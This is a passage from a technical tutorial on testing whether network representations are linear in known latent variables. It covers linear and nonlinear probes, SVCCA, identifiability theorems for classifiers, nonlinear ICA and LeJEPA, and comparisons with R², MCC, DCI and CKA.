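The nonlinear probe needs more data, and poor training may keep it from finding a curved relation. A nonlinear score below the linear one usually indicates overfitting. A powerful probe might also recover the latent from raw pixels, so its success shows only that the layer contains the information.

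When a simulator generates the images, the activations often can't contain noise. If the listed latents completely determine the image and the network is deterministic, its activations are a fixed function of the latents. Given enough examples, a score below 1 then means that the layer has lost information about the latents or encodes it nonlinearly.

### Paired probes on a robot world model

In *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used paired probes to study world models for robots, networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. Their models use a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), so they predict the representation of the next image instead of its pixels. The baseline, LeWM, learns only from this prediction task. Their model, PSG-JEPA, has the same architecture but also learns to predict the robot's physical state from each representation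 and the change in its joint angles from pairs of representations.

They froze the trained networks and fitted two probes, a ridge regression and a small neural network, to data from a simulated robot arm. Whole episodes went into either the training set or the test set. For changes over time, such as velocities, the probes received the representations of two successive images. The correlations between predicted and true values on the test episodes for PSG-JEPA were:

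| Quantity | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the robot's hand | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Gripper state | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Yaw (horizontal rotation) of the hand | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Joint positions | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Action | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Joint velocities | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gripper velocity | 0.69 | 0.76 |

The hand's position is almost perfectly linear in the representation, but yaw is less so. Based on the squared correlations, the linear probe leaves about 12% of yaw's variance unexplained and the nonlinear probe about 4%, so much of what the linear probe misses is encoded nonlinearly. This may be because yaw is an angle, and a raw angle is hard to predict linearly.

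For joint positions, the linear probe leaves 31% of the variance unexplained, and the nonlinear probe does no better. So there is no sign that a nonlinear relation explains the shortfall, though a larger probe might reveal one. For gripper velocity, the nonlinear probe does better than the linear one, so part of the relation is nonlinear, but even the nonlinear probe leaves about 42% of the variance unexplained. The probe scores have no error bars, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be noise.

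The LeWM baseline shows why a low linear score also needs a nonlinear comparison. Neither the linear nor the nonlinear probe had a correlation with yaw above 0.11. The linear result alone would have left open whether LeWM encoded yaw nonlinearly, but the failure of both probes makes it more likely that the information was missing or very hard to extract.

PSG-JEPA's high scores for the robot's state are less surprising given that the state was one of its training targets. When Yan and colleagues removed that target, the mean linear correlation over the four state quantities fell from 0.94 to 0.69, almost the same as LeWM's 0.68. Gripper velocity was never an explicit target, but its linear correlation was still higher for PSG-JEPA (0.69) than for LeWM (0.44).

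### The range of the latents

The sampled range of a latent affects a curved relation even more than a noisy one. If z is uniform with mean m and extends a distance w to either side, the absolute correlation between z and z² is

|m|/√(m² + w²/15).

A layer that contains only z² would score 0.996 if z ran from 1 to 2, 0.97 from 0 to 1, 0.79 from −0.5 to 1, and 0 from −1 to 1, even though the network is the same in all four tests. A claim of linearity therefore applies only to the range tested, and two networks' scores are comparable only if the latents had the same distribution.

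Because of this dependence, we can test for linearity by fitting the regression on one part of the range and checking it on another. The prediction 0.19 + 0.94·z², fitted between 0 and 1, gives 3.94 at z = 2, almost double the true value. A linear relation would still hold there, apart from noise. Failure outside the fitted range is harder to interpret if the network never saw such inputs in training, because it may behave differently on them.

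### What to report

A reader can judge a score only with enough information to work out the chance level and see how the test was set up. A report should state:

- the number of independent examples in the fitting and test sets, and how the split treats related examples;
- the number of neurons, retained components and latent dimensions, and the share of variance retained;
- the distribution, range and encoding of each latent;
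- the in-sample and held-out scores, with every canonical correlation as well as the mean;
- held-out R² for each latent from a linear and a nonlinear probe;
- the same scores for shuffled latents, an untrained network and the raw input;
- the variation between networks trained from different random seeds.

The individual correlations matter because a good average can hide a missing direction. Han, Matthes and Shen (2026), in *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA Under Latent Distributional Priors*, trained several methods on the rendered images of 3DIdent with seven latents. Barlow Twins, which makes the representations of paired images agree while keeping their coordinates uncorrelated, reached an average R² of 85%. But the largest angle between the learned and true subspaces was about 74°, a canonical correlation of only 0.28, so the network had nearly lost one direction. It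 had recovered the rest almost perfectly, since the mean angle was 17° and the other six angles must have averaged about 8°. The best method, DeepCCA, had an average R² of 98% and a largest angle of 11°.

The strength of the evidence depends on how the score compares with those of raw pixels and an untrained network. On the ball images, where raw pixels score 0.93, a held-out score of 0.95 would be a small improvement. If on another dataset the pixels and an untrained network both scored 0.2, a trained network's held-out score of 0.6 would be good evidence that training had made the latents more linearly accessible. But 0.6 would still be far too low to show that the latents were a linear function of the layer.

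## When should a trained network be linear in the true latents?

The way many networks make predictions gives one reason to look for a linear relation. Roeder and colleagues proved in 2020 that if two networks of a common type assign the same probabilities, their representations must be linear functions of each other. This theorem relates learned representations only to each other, so showing that a representation is linear in the true latents also requires assumptions about how the data were generated.

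### Why two networks agree

The theorem covers networks that take the inner product of a representation h(x) with a vector w_y for each possible answer y, and turn the results into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(y | x) = exp(w_y · h(x)) / Σ exp(w_y′ · h(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. In an image classifier, h is the last hidden layer and w_y is the row of final weights for class y. In the language model GPT-2, h is the last layer's activity at some point in a text, and each w_y belongs to a possible next token (a word or part of one).

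The theorem is about the function h rather than the weights, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections doesn't change the output. Suppose two networks with m-dimensional representations h and h′ assign the same probability to every answer for every input x. Suppose also that they meet a diversity condition, which requires m pairs of answers (a, b) whose difference vectors w_a − w_b are linearly independent in both networks. Then h′(x) = Ah(x) for some invertible matrix A.

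1. Equal probabilities have equal ratios. In the ratio p(a | x)/p(b | x), the sum in the denominator of the softmax cancels, so exp((w_a − w_b) · h(x)) = exp((w′_a − w′_b) · h′(x)).
2. Taking logarithms gives (w_a − w_b) · h(x) = (w′_a − w′_b) · h′(x), which is linear in both representations.
3. Collect the m difference vectors as the columns of a matrix L for the first network and L′ for the second. Then Lᵀh(x) = L′ᵀh′(x). The diversity condition makes both matrices invertible, so h′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀh(x), and this matrix is the same for every input.

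Biases in the final layer would only add a constant. CCA is unaffected by added constants and invertible linear maps, so every canonical correlation between the two representations is 1.

The diversity condition requires at least m + 1 possible answers. Language models can easily meet it, since the smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 512 neurons in its last hidden layer can't, because ten classes give at most nine independent differences. The first two steps still imply that nine weighted sums of its neurons match those of any network with the same probabilities, but they don't constrain the rest of the layer. This roughly fits the ten or so shared directions that Kornblith and colleagues found in such a layer.

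Roeder and colleagues tested how closely trained networks approach this ideal. In a toy problem, they divided points in a plane into 18 classes by angle and trained pairs of networks with two-dimensional representations. The labels came from a network of the same architecture, so the trained networks could in principle match them exactly. The mean canonical correlation rose to its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 to pick out which patch from the bottom half of an image belonged with a given patch from the top half. The similarity between separately trained networks rose during training and was higher with more data and with more hidden units, from 64 to 8,192.

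The largest test used about 2,000 sentences and four sizes of GPT-2, comparing the last layer and three earlier ones. SVCCA was applied to every pair of models with 16, 64, 256 and 768 components, where 768 is the full width of the smallest model. On average, the last layers were much more strongly correlated across models than the earlier ones. The theorem applies only loosely here, because the four models have different widths and do not assign the same probabilities. It also does not cover earlier layers, so their lower similarity is not evidence for or against it.

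### What it takes to match the truth

Two networks can have an SVCCA score of 1 with each other without being linear in the latents. In the ball example, let the position p vary symmetrically around zero and independently of the brightness s. Suppose the log ratio of any two labels' probabilities is a weighted sum of p² and s plus a constant. Two perfectly trained networks with two-dimensional representations would both be linear in (p², s), so SVCCA between them would give 1. Each would have canonical correlations of 1 and 0 with the true latents (p, s), which average to a score of 0.5.

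Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, point out this difference between Roeder's theorem and results about the true latents. Their own proof follows nearly the same steps, with the true latents in place of the second network. If different latents always produce different images and the network has learned the true label probabilities, Bayes' theorem gives

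(w_a − w_b) · h(x) = log p(z | a) − log p(z | b) + constant,

where p(z | a) is the density of the latents among examples with label a. The left side is linear in h. If the right side is linear in z, and there are enough sufficiently different labels, then h and z are linear functions of each other. What matters is therefore how the distribution of the latents changes from one label to another.

### Nonlinear independent component analysis

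Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent latents from observations that mix them. If the mixing is nonlinear, independence alone isn't enough to recover them. For example, take two independent standard normal latents and rotate each point (z₁, z₂) around the origin by an angle proportional to its distance from the origin. This distorts the plane into a spiral, but the new coordinates are still independent and standard normal, so no test of independence could distinguish them from the true latents.

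*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) solves this problem with an auxiliary variable u that accompanies each observation x, such as the time, the previous observation or a class label. The latents must be independent of one another given u, but their distributions must change with u. A network learns to distinguish real pairs (x, u) from pairs with a randomly chosen u. To do this well, it has to represent how the distribution of x depends on u, and that dependence comes entirely from the latents.

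How much the network recovers depends on how u affects the latents. If its effect is strong and varied enough, and the learned map is invertible, the network recovers each latent separately, but only up to its own nonlinear curve. A linear relation appears in a simpler case, where each latent's density has the form

p(zᵢ | u) = Qᵢ(zᵢ) exp(qᵢ(zᵢ)λᵢ(u)) / Zᵢ(u).

Here u affects zᵢ only through the product qᵢ(zᵢ)λᵢ(u). Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that, given at least d + 1 suitably different values of u, the functions q₁(z₁), …, q_d(z_d) are linear in the representation.

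These functions depend on how u changes each latent's distribution. If u shifts the mean of a normally distributed latent but not its variance, then qᵢ(zᵢ) = zᵢ, and the latent itself is linear in the representation. If u changes only the variance of a latent with mean zero, then qᵢ(zᵢ) = zᵢ², and the network can't recover the sign. Hyvärinen and colleagues therefore compared the absolute values of the true and estimated latents in their simulations of this second case. Ideally, SVCCA would give a score of 0 against zᵢ and 1 against zᵢ². Where such a theory applies, the latent table should contain the function of each latent that the theory predicts.

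Class labels can serve as u, but not all labels meet the independence condition. Suppose a label records whether z₁ + z₂ is positive. Among examples with a positive sum, a very negative z₁ can occur only with a large z₂, so the latents are not independent given the label. Hyvärinen and colleagues warn that this problem is likely whenever u is a deterministic function of the observation.

### Ordinary classifiers

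Reizinger and colleagues assume a different distribution, which makes the log ratios linear without requiring independent latents. The latents lie on the unit sphere in d dimensions, and each class c has a unit vector v_c at the centre of its cluster. Within a class, the density of z is proportional to exp(κv_c · z), so κ controls how tight the cluster is. The log ratio for classes a and b is κ(v_a − v_b) · z, which is linear in z.

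They prove that a classifier that minimises the cross-entropy loss (the average negative log probability of the correct label) has a representation linear in z, if the class vectors are numerous and spread out enough. The same holds for a network that learns to give every training example its own label. In simulations, they passed the latents through an invertible neural network, trained classifiers on the output and predicted the latents by linear regression. The held-out R² values were:

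| Latents | Classes | Distribution within a class | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | as assumed, κ = 10 | 99.8% |
| 5 | 10 | as assumed, κ = 10 | 97.5% |
| 10 | 100 | as assumed, κ = 10 | 97.2% |
| 20 | 100 | as assumed, κ = 10 | 82.1% |
| 5 | 100 | as assumed, κ = 50 | 65.5% |
| 5 | 100 | normal | 99.6% |
| 5 | 100 | Laplace | 85.4% |

Normal clusters may have given a good result because normal distributions with equal variances also have log ratios linear in z. Laplace distributions have sharp peaks, which put kinks in the log ratios. But the lowest score, and the drop with 20 latents, occurred in settings that satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The theorem describes the best possible network, which training may not find.

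Reizinger and colleagues also trained image classifiers to recognise only an object's category, then used linear regression to predict its other latents. On Shapes 3D, a set of rendered scenes, predictions of object size had a correlation of 0.21 with the true values when made from raw pixels and 0.99 when made from a convolutional network's representation. For horizontal position, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.83 on photographs of a robot arm, and from 0.92 to 0.99 on dSprites, a set of simple white shapes.

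The theorem probably doesn't explain these results. dSprites has only three shapes, so a perfect classifier needs at most two directions of its 512-neuron layer, and it doesn't need the position. The position may instead be linearly accessible because of the convolutional architecture. A comparison with untrained networks could help settle this, but the experiment compared the trained networks only with pixels. Reizinger and colleagues did include untrained networks in a test on ImageNet photographs with human annotations. Linear classifiers predicted most of the annotated factors from trained networks with above-chance accuracy, but pixels or untrained networks were enough for some factors, such as whether an image was unusually dark or bright.

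### Gaussian latents and LeJEPA

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves a result for LeJEPA, a method that trains an encoder without labels on pairs of related observations, such as two nearby video frames. One part of the loss pulls the two representations together. The other, SIGReg, pushes the overall distribution of representations towards a standard normal distribution, so that the encoder can't give every input the same representation.

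The theorem assumes that the latents are independent and standard normal, and that the second observation in each pair comes from

z′ = rz + √(1 − r²)·η,

where η is fresh standard normal noise and r, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between a latent's two values. It also assumes that the representation h has as many dimensions as z and exactly follows a standard normal distribution. Each coordinate of h then has variance 1, so the expected squared distance between the two representations is

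2d − 2(E[h₁(z)h₁(z′)] + … + E[h_d(z)h_d(z′)]).

Minimising the distance therefore means making each coordinate as strongly correlated as possible between the two observations.

Any nonlinearity weakens this correlation. For a single latent, z itself has a correlation of r between the two observations. The standardised square, (z² − 1)/√2, has a correlation of only r², and the corresponding cubic polynomial has r³. These are the Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another and can be added together to form any function of z with finite variance. If a share a₁ of a coordinate's variance is linear, a₂ is quadratic and so on, its correlation between the observations is

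a₁r + a₂r² + a₃r³ + … ≤ r,

with equality only if the coordinate is entirely linear. At r = 0.9, a linear coordinate has a correlation of 0.9, while one that is half linear and half quadratic has 0.855. The same argument covers products of different latents. The best encoder is therefore linear, and the normal distribution of its output forces h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection. The spiral distortion, which Klindt and colleagues use as a test case, meets the distribution requirement perfectly but has a higher loss because it is nonlinear.

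Other distributions break the guarantee because the function that changes least between observations is no longer a straight line. For a latent that changes through small random steps of constant size, this function φ satisfies

φ″ + (log p)′φ′ = −λφ,

where p is the latent's density and λ is a positive constant. If φ is a straight line, φ″ is zero and φ′ is constant, so (log p)′ must be linear in z. The logarithm of the density is then quadratic, which makes the distribution normal. Klindt and colleagues prove that the normal distribution is the only one with a linear guarantee among worlds with independent latents, additive noise and a distribution that stays the same over time. They checked their proofs by computer in the Lean proof assistant, taking some standard results as given.

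The score can still be high without the guarantee. For example, suppose a latent moves randomly between reflecting boundaries at 0 and 1 and is uniformly distributed. Its slowest function, cos(πz), is curved, but the absolute value of its correlation with z is about 0.993. When Klindt and colleagues varied the latent distribution from heavy-tailed to nearly uniform, linear recovery was best for the normal distribution, as the theorem predicts.

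The largest LeJEPA simulations used an invertible network to mix between 2 and 4,096 normally distributed latents. Up to 2,048 latents, linear regression from the LeJEPA representation to the true latents had an R² above 0.999. Regression from the raw observations had an R² of about 0.77 at 2,048 latents, so much of the relation was still linear after mixing. With 4,096 latents, the representation's R² fell to 0.66, but training on batches of 1,024 examples instead of 256 raised it to 0.999. The encoder's architecture was matched to the mixing network, which made the task easier than it would be for an unknown rendering process.

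Results were less clear for images of a robot arm with two joints. When Klindt and colleagues drew pairs of joint angles from the assumed normal distribution, R² rose from 0.67 at r = 0.3 to 0.95 at r = 0.99. When they trained on pairs of frames from the robot's goal-directed movements instead, the total R² for predicting the representation from the joint angles never exceeded 0.5, and it was negative when the frames were close together. Predicting the joint angles from the representation matters more for a test against ground truth, and it worked better. With frames eight steps apart, R² was 0.80 for the first joint and 0.78 for the second.

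These movements violated several assumptions, so the low scores can't be attributed to the non-normal distribution alone. The joints also moved at different speeds, with correlations of 0.999 and 0.996 between angles two frames apart, and the representation predicted the second joint with an R² of only 0.01. For a normal latent with a correlation of 0.999, the standardised square has a correlation of about 0.998, which is higher than the second joint's 0.996. The encoder may therefore have used its second dimension for a nonlinear function of the slower joint. An exactly normal representation would rule out that solution, but SIGReg enforces normality only approximately.

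Linear recovery also depends on the encoder's number of output dimensions. In a simulation with eight latents, an encoder with fewer than eight outputs recovered about as many latents as it had outputs and represented the rest poorly. A low average score can therefore mean that the layer is too narrow, even if it is perfectly linear in the latents it does contain.

Even a perfect LeJEPA encoder leaves the rotation Q unknown. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) resolve this in *DSReg* by examining which observed variables each coordinate affects. If z₁ affects one set of pixels and z₂ another, the mixtures (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 each affect both sets. They prove that the rotation with the fewest dependencies between coordinates and observed variables recovers every latent up to order and sign, as long as no two latents affect exactly the same observed variables and the effects do not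 cancel. Choosing this rotation can't change the SVCCA score, which is the same for any rotation of the layer.

### When training is only nearly perfect

All these theorems describe optimal networks, and real training stops short of the optimum. For LeJEPA, Klindt and colleagues prove that a small shortfall does limited damage. Let δ be the amount by which the distance loss exceeds its minimum, and let ε measure how far the covariance matrix of h is from the identity. Then some rotation or reflection Q satisfies

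E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², where D = δ/(2r(1 − r)).

For a single latent with r = 0.9, ε = 0 and an excess loss of 0.018, D is 0.1, so the squared error is at most 0.11, compared with a variance of 1. At r = 0.99, the same excess loss gives a bound of about 1.7, which is too weak to be useful.

Classifiers have no comparable guarantee based on their loss. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that two networks can assign almost identical probabilities while their representations remain far from linearly related. A small example shows how. Suppose a network with a two-dimensional representation places the images of four classes at four points:

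| Class | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| C | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| D | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

In each network, the vector w_y for a class has length t and points in the same direction as the class's images. No linear map turns the first arrangement into the second, because A and C are opposite each other in the first but at right angles in the second, and a linear map would have to keep them opposite. If the classes are equally common, the canonical correlations are 1 and 0, so the SVCCA score is 0.5.

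The length t doesn't affect the representations, but it greatly affects the probabilities. For an image of class A, the first network assigns equal probabilities to B and D and a lower one to C, while the second assigns equal probabilities to C and D and a lower one to B. As t grows, both networks put nearly all the probability on A, so the two distributions become closer. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, which is the average log ratio of their probabilities weighted by the first distribution, falls from 0.13 at t = 3 to 0.0005 at t = 10, while the SVCCA score stays at 0.5.

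Nielsen and colleagues use the same construction in the general case. They rearrange the clusters and their class vectors, then lengthen the vectors. In their simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the length rose from 3 to 18, while the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001. Roeder's proof does not extend to nearly equal probabilities because it uses the logarithms of all of them, and the logarithms of two nearly equal probabilities, such as 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, can differ greatly.

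This also affects tests against ground truth. If the first network's coordinates were the true latents, the second network would classify almost perfectly and still score 0.5. The problem is worst when each image clearly belongs to one class. It may explain why Reizinger and colleagues found an R² of only 65.5% for tight clusters, where the wrong classes have tiny probabilities and contribute little to the loss. They suggest instead that examples within a tight cluster overlap too much.

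Nielsen and colleagues then define a distance between distributions that does control the representations. For each label y, it compares the two networks' log probabilities across inputs:

standard deviation over x of [log p(y | x)/ψ(y) − log p′(y | x)/ψ′(y)].

Here ψ(y) is the standard deviation over inputs of log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) for a fixed reference label y₀, and ψ′(y) is the same quantity for the second network. The full distance takes the largest such value over the labels, makes a matching comparison with inputs and labels swapped, and adds two small terms that make it a metric. Unlikely labels count as much as likely ones. Dividing by ψ also removes the effect of longer class vectors, so the distance stayed at about 1.32 throughout the simulation in which the KL divergence fell almost to zero.

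If this distance is at most ε, and certain matrices are invertible, the dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2mε, where m is the number of dimensions. This dissimilarity is based on covariances instead of canonical correlations, and a value of 0 means that an invertible linear map connects the representations. Since it cannot exceed 1, the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2m), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.005 for a hundred.

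Nielsen and colleagues found rearranged clusters in trained networks too. They compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers with two-dimensional representations that differed only in their training run. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between the representations was 0.55. The truck cluster lay between the cars and the ships in one network and between the cars and the horses in the other. The KL divergence was about 1.13, so the networks' predicted probabilities were not nearly equal, even though their performance was similar. Representing ten classes in only two dimensions probably also makes such rearrangements more likely than in an ordinary classifier.

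Larger networks may avoid some of this. Nielsen and colleagues trained twenty networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 neurons per layer, on a simple task of classifying points in a plane. The wider networks were closer to one another on the new distance and had more similar representations, which agrees with the effect of network size that Roeder and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

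## How does SVCCA compare with regression, MCC and CKA?

Measures of how well a layer matches known latents differ mainly in which changes to the layer leave the score unchanged. The table compares five layers with two independent latents of variance 1, assuming unlimited data. The divisor in the SVCCA score is the number of latents.

| Layer | SVCCA | Mean R² | MCC | DCI disentanglement | Linear CKA |
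|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ and z₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| 5z₁ and z₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| z₁ only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| z₁, z₂ and 48 unrelated neurons of variance 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |

Both latents are linear functions of every layer except the fourth. Only SVCCA and regression reflect this in all five rows. The other measures test for different properties.

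### Linear regression

The mean squared canonical correlation is the average R² for the whitened latents, so SVCCA and a linear probe differ mainly in how they weight and average the same information. The probe's practical advantages are that it gives a result for each named latent and makes the direction of prediction explicit.

In *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026), Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues used R² as their main measure of linear recovery. They placed latents on a sphere in three dimensions, turned them into observations in five ways, and trained encoders by contrastive learning. When the two members of a training pair could differ in every latent, R² was at least 0.99 for all five. When the first coordinate was always the same within a pair, R² fell to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four and to 0.72 for the fifth.

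A modified loss gave an R² of 0.60 to 0.65 in every case. Because this R² is an average over three coordinates, the encoder could have recovered two almost perfectly and lost the third, or partly recovered all three. R² for each coordinate would show which happened.

The theorem guarantees recovery up to a rotation or reflection, which is stricter than R² normally tests. An R² of 1 is enough to show this here because the latents and the representations both have length 1, and the only linear maps from a sphere onto itself are rotations and reflections.

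### MCC and DCI

The mean correlation coefficient is

MCC = (1/d) · max over π of Σⱼ |corr(zⱼ, h_π(j))|,

where π assigns a different coordinate of the representation to each latent. It is the most common measure in research on recovering latents. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA, and found that 25 used MCC, nine used R² and two used DCI. MCC suits the claim that each latent has its own coordinate. With rank correlations instead of ordinary ones, it also gives a perfect score when each coordinate is an increasing or decreasing curve of one latent.

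The "weak" version of MCC aligns the two sets of variables with CCA before matching coordinates. Canonical variates from different pairs are uncorrelated, so the best assignment matches each one with its own partner, and the score is the mean canonical correlation. Weak MCC is therefore essentially SVCCA without the PCA step. The score also depends on how many pairs are averaged. Willetts and Paige compared representations with 50, 90 or 200 dimensions but aligned only 20, so their weak MCC describes the 20 best-matched directions, not the whole representation.

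DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. It starts with a probe that predicts each latent from all the coordinates and records how important each coordinate is for each latent. For coordinate i, let pᵢⱼ be the share of its total importance that goes to latent j. Its disentanglement is

Dᵢ = 1 + (Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ)/log d,

which is 1 if the coordinate helps to predict only one latent and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. With two latents and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.53. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to coordinates with more total importance. Completeness applies the same formula to each latent's importance across the coordinates, and informativeness measures how accurate the predictions are. A layer can therefore have perfect disentanglement and poor informativeness.

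### CKA and projection-weighted CCA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two representations arrange the same examples. For each representation, it computes the inner product of every pair of examples, then measures how well the two resulting tables agree. With centred data, linear CKA simplifies to

CKA = ‖HᵀZ‖² / (‖HᵀH‖ · ‖ZᵀZ‖),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Rotating either representation leaves all its inner products unchanged, and multiplying it by a constant cancels out. Stretching it along one direction changes the score.

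Kornblith and colleagues show how CKA relates to CCA. Let λᵢ and μⱼ be the variances of the principal components of H and Z, and let uᵢ and wⱼ be those components scaled to length 1. The sum of squared canonical correlations is the sum of (uᵢ·wⱼ)² over all i and j. The numerator of CKA is proportional to the same sum with each term multiplied by λᵢμⱼ. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) likewise describes CKA as CCA with extra eigenvalue terms.

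These weights explain the low CKA values in the table. In the layer with 5z₁ and z₂, the first neuron has 25 times the variance of the second, so CKA depends almost entirely on z₁. Its score of 0.73 is barely higher than the 0.71 for a layer that lacks z₂. In the last row, the unrelated neurons add to ‖HᵀH‖ but not to the numerator. With k such neurons, CKA is √(2/(2 + k)), which falls towards zero as k grows, even though both latents remain perfectly readable.

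*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* notes that the usual CKA estimator gives inflated scores when there are few examples. It uses an unbiased estimator, whose scores are near zero when two representations agree no more than by chance. CKA can also use nonlinear kernels. A narrow Gaussian kernel, for example, emphasises whether the same examples are close neighbours in both representations.

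Projection-weighted CCA, which Morcos and colleagues proposed in 2018, keeps the canonical correlations but replaces their plain average with

Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, where αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨vᵢ, xⱼ⟩|.

Here vᵢ is the canonical variate of pair i on one chosen side, and the xⱼ are the original variables on that side. Canonical pairs that account for more of those variables get more weight. Kornblith and colleagues prove that squaring both the correlations and the inner products gives the share of variance in the chosen side that a linear regression on the other side explains.

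Taking the projection weights from the standardised latents therefore moves the SVCCA average towards the average R² of a linear probe. In the earlier example, where the layer contains only the sum of two strongly correlated latents, SVCCA gives 0.5 and the average R² is 0.95. Projection weighting gives 0.81, because the sum accounts for most of both latents. Taking the weights from the layer would favour latents that account for much of the layer's activity.

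### The case against SVCCA for comparing networks

In the layer-matching test by Kornblith and colleagues described earlier, SVCCA found the right layer of a convolutional network at most 15.1% of the time. Linear CKA found it 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4% and projection-weighted CCA 11.1%.

The gap between linear CKA and SVCCA disappeared on Transformer encoders. Depending on where in each sublayer the activations were read, linear CKA matched layers correctly 74% to 96% of the time, and SVCCA with squared correlations 85% to 91%. SVCCA did better at three of the four positions. SVCCA therefore doesn't fail on every architecture, but its failure on the convolutional networks is a good reason to distrust it for matching layers in an unfamiliar one.

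*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) examines whether similarity measures respond to changes that matter and not to other changes. It compares pairs of BERT language models trained from different random seeds. According to projection-weighted CCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer in its own network. CKA did better, rating layer 7 of the first model as closer to layer 7 of the second than to layer 4 or 10 of its own network.

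CKA did worse in their second test. They deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, until the measured change was larger than the difference between two random seeds. They also trained linear probes to classify the sentiment of sentences from the remaining components. With all components, the probes were 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Measure | Components deleted before the change stood out | Probe accuracy at that point |
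|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one representation to bring it as close as possible to the other and measures the remaining distance. It also did consistently well in a larger set of comparisons, where Ding and colleagues checked whether representations that were further apart also differed more in accuracy. They did not test SVCCA. They concentrated on projection-weighted CCA because it performed far better than plain averages of canonical correlations.

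*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, covering 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Its six tests included checking whether a measure could group networks by how many of their training labels were random, and whether it gave nearby layers higher similarity scores than distant ones. No measure was best everywhere. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. SVCCA did not stand out, and CCA-based measures were generally weaker than those based on alignment, pairwise similarities or nearest neighbours.

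SVCCA's results varied widely between tests. On a residual network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, SVCCA and CKA both perfectly separated the networks with random labels from the others. But the rank correlation between the similarity of layers and their closeness was only 0.20 for SVCCA, against 0.87 for CKA. On one of the graph networks, SVCCA was better than CKA at identifying random labels, scoring 0.80 to CKA's 0.66.

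### Does the criticism apply to known latents?

Most of the evidence for preferring CKA to SVCCA doesn't carry over to tests against known latent variables, because it comes from experiments that compared one learned representation with another. Emphasising the large principal components helps when matching layers, since separately trained networks tend to share them. In a test against ground truth, however, a measure that depends on the scale of each direction can give a low score to a perfectly linear relation.

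For example, each sublayer in the transformers that Kornblith and colleagues studied includes a step that multiplies every channel by its own constant. CKA revealed a pattern in the activations after this step that CCA could not, because CCA gives identical results before and after the step. This is an advantage of CKA for describing the network, but the step cannot change which latents a linear probe can recover unless one of the constants is zero.

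The deletion test by Ding and colleagues is an argument against using CKA for known latents. Their probe lost more than half of its advantage over guessing before CKA changed by an unusual amount. A latent in low-variance components, like the hard features in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, could vanish from a layer with almost no effect on CKA. SVCCA can also miss such a latent, but only if the PCA threshold removes it, which raising the threshold prevents.

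Ding and colleagues also judged the similarity measures partly by how well they tracked the accuracy of linear probes. Researchers who know the latents can train those probes directly and do not need a similarity measure as a substitute. In one of their tests, Klabunde and colleagues added artificial clues to the training data to check whether a measure could distinguish networks that relied on them to different degrees. With one vision network, SVCCA scored 0.55 and CKA 1.00. Here too, a probe for the clue would have measured directly how linearly accessible it was in each network.

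The problems with noisy directions and small samples do carry over, and held-out evaluation is the main defence against them. CKA or Procrustes is the better choice when the hypothesis is about distances between examples. For instance, the theorem for LeJEPA predicts that the representation is a rotation or reflection of the latents. A layer containing 5z₁ and z₂ would violate that prediction, although SVCCA and R² would both be 1.

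### Testing the measures on constructed representations

Joshi and colleagues tested measures of latent recovery without training any networks. They drew latents at random and applied a known transformation to produce each representation, so they knew the correct score. Most experiments used five latents and 1,000 examples, with a fifth of the examples held out for measures that need a trained probe. They tested MCC, R², DCI and several measures based on mutual information or conditional independence, but not CCA or SVCCA. We therefore have to infer how SVCCA would behave in each case from its definition.

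#### Correlated latents

Correlation between latents can make MCC treat a mixed representation as an unmixed one. Suppose two latents have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the representation is h = (z₁ + εz₂, εz₁ + z₂) with ε between 0 and 1. Each latent's correlation with its matching coordinate is

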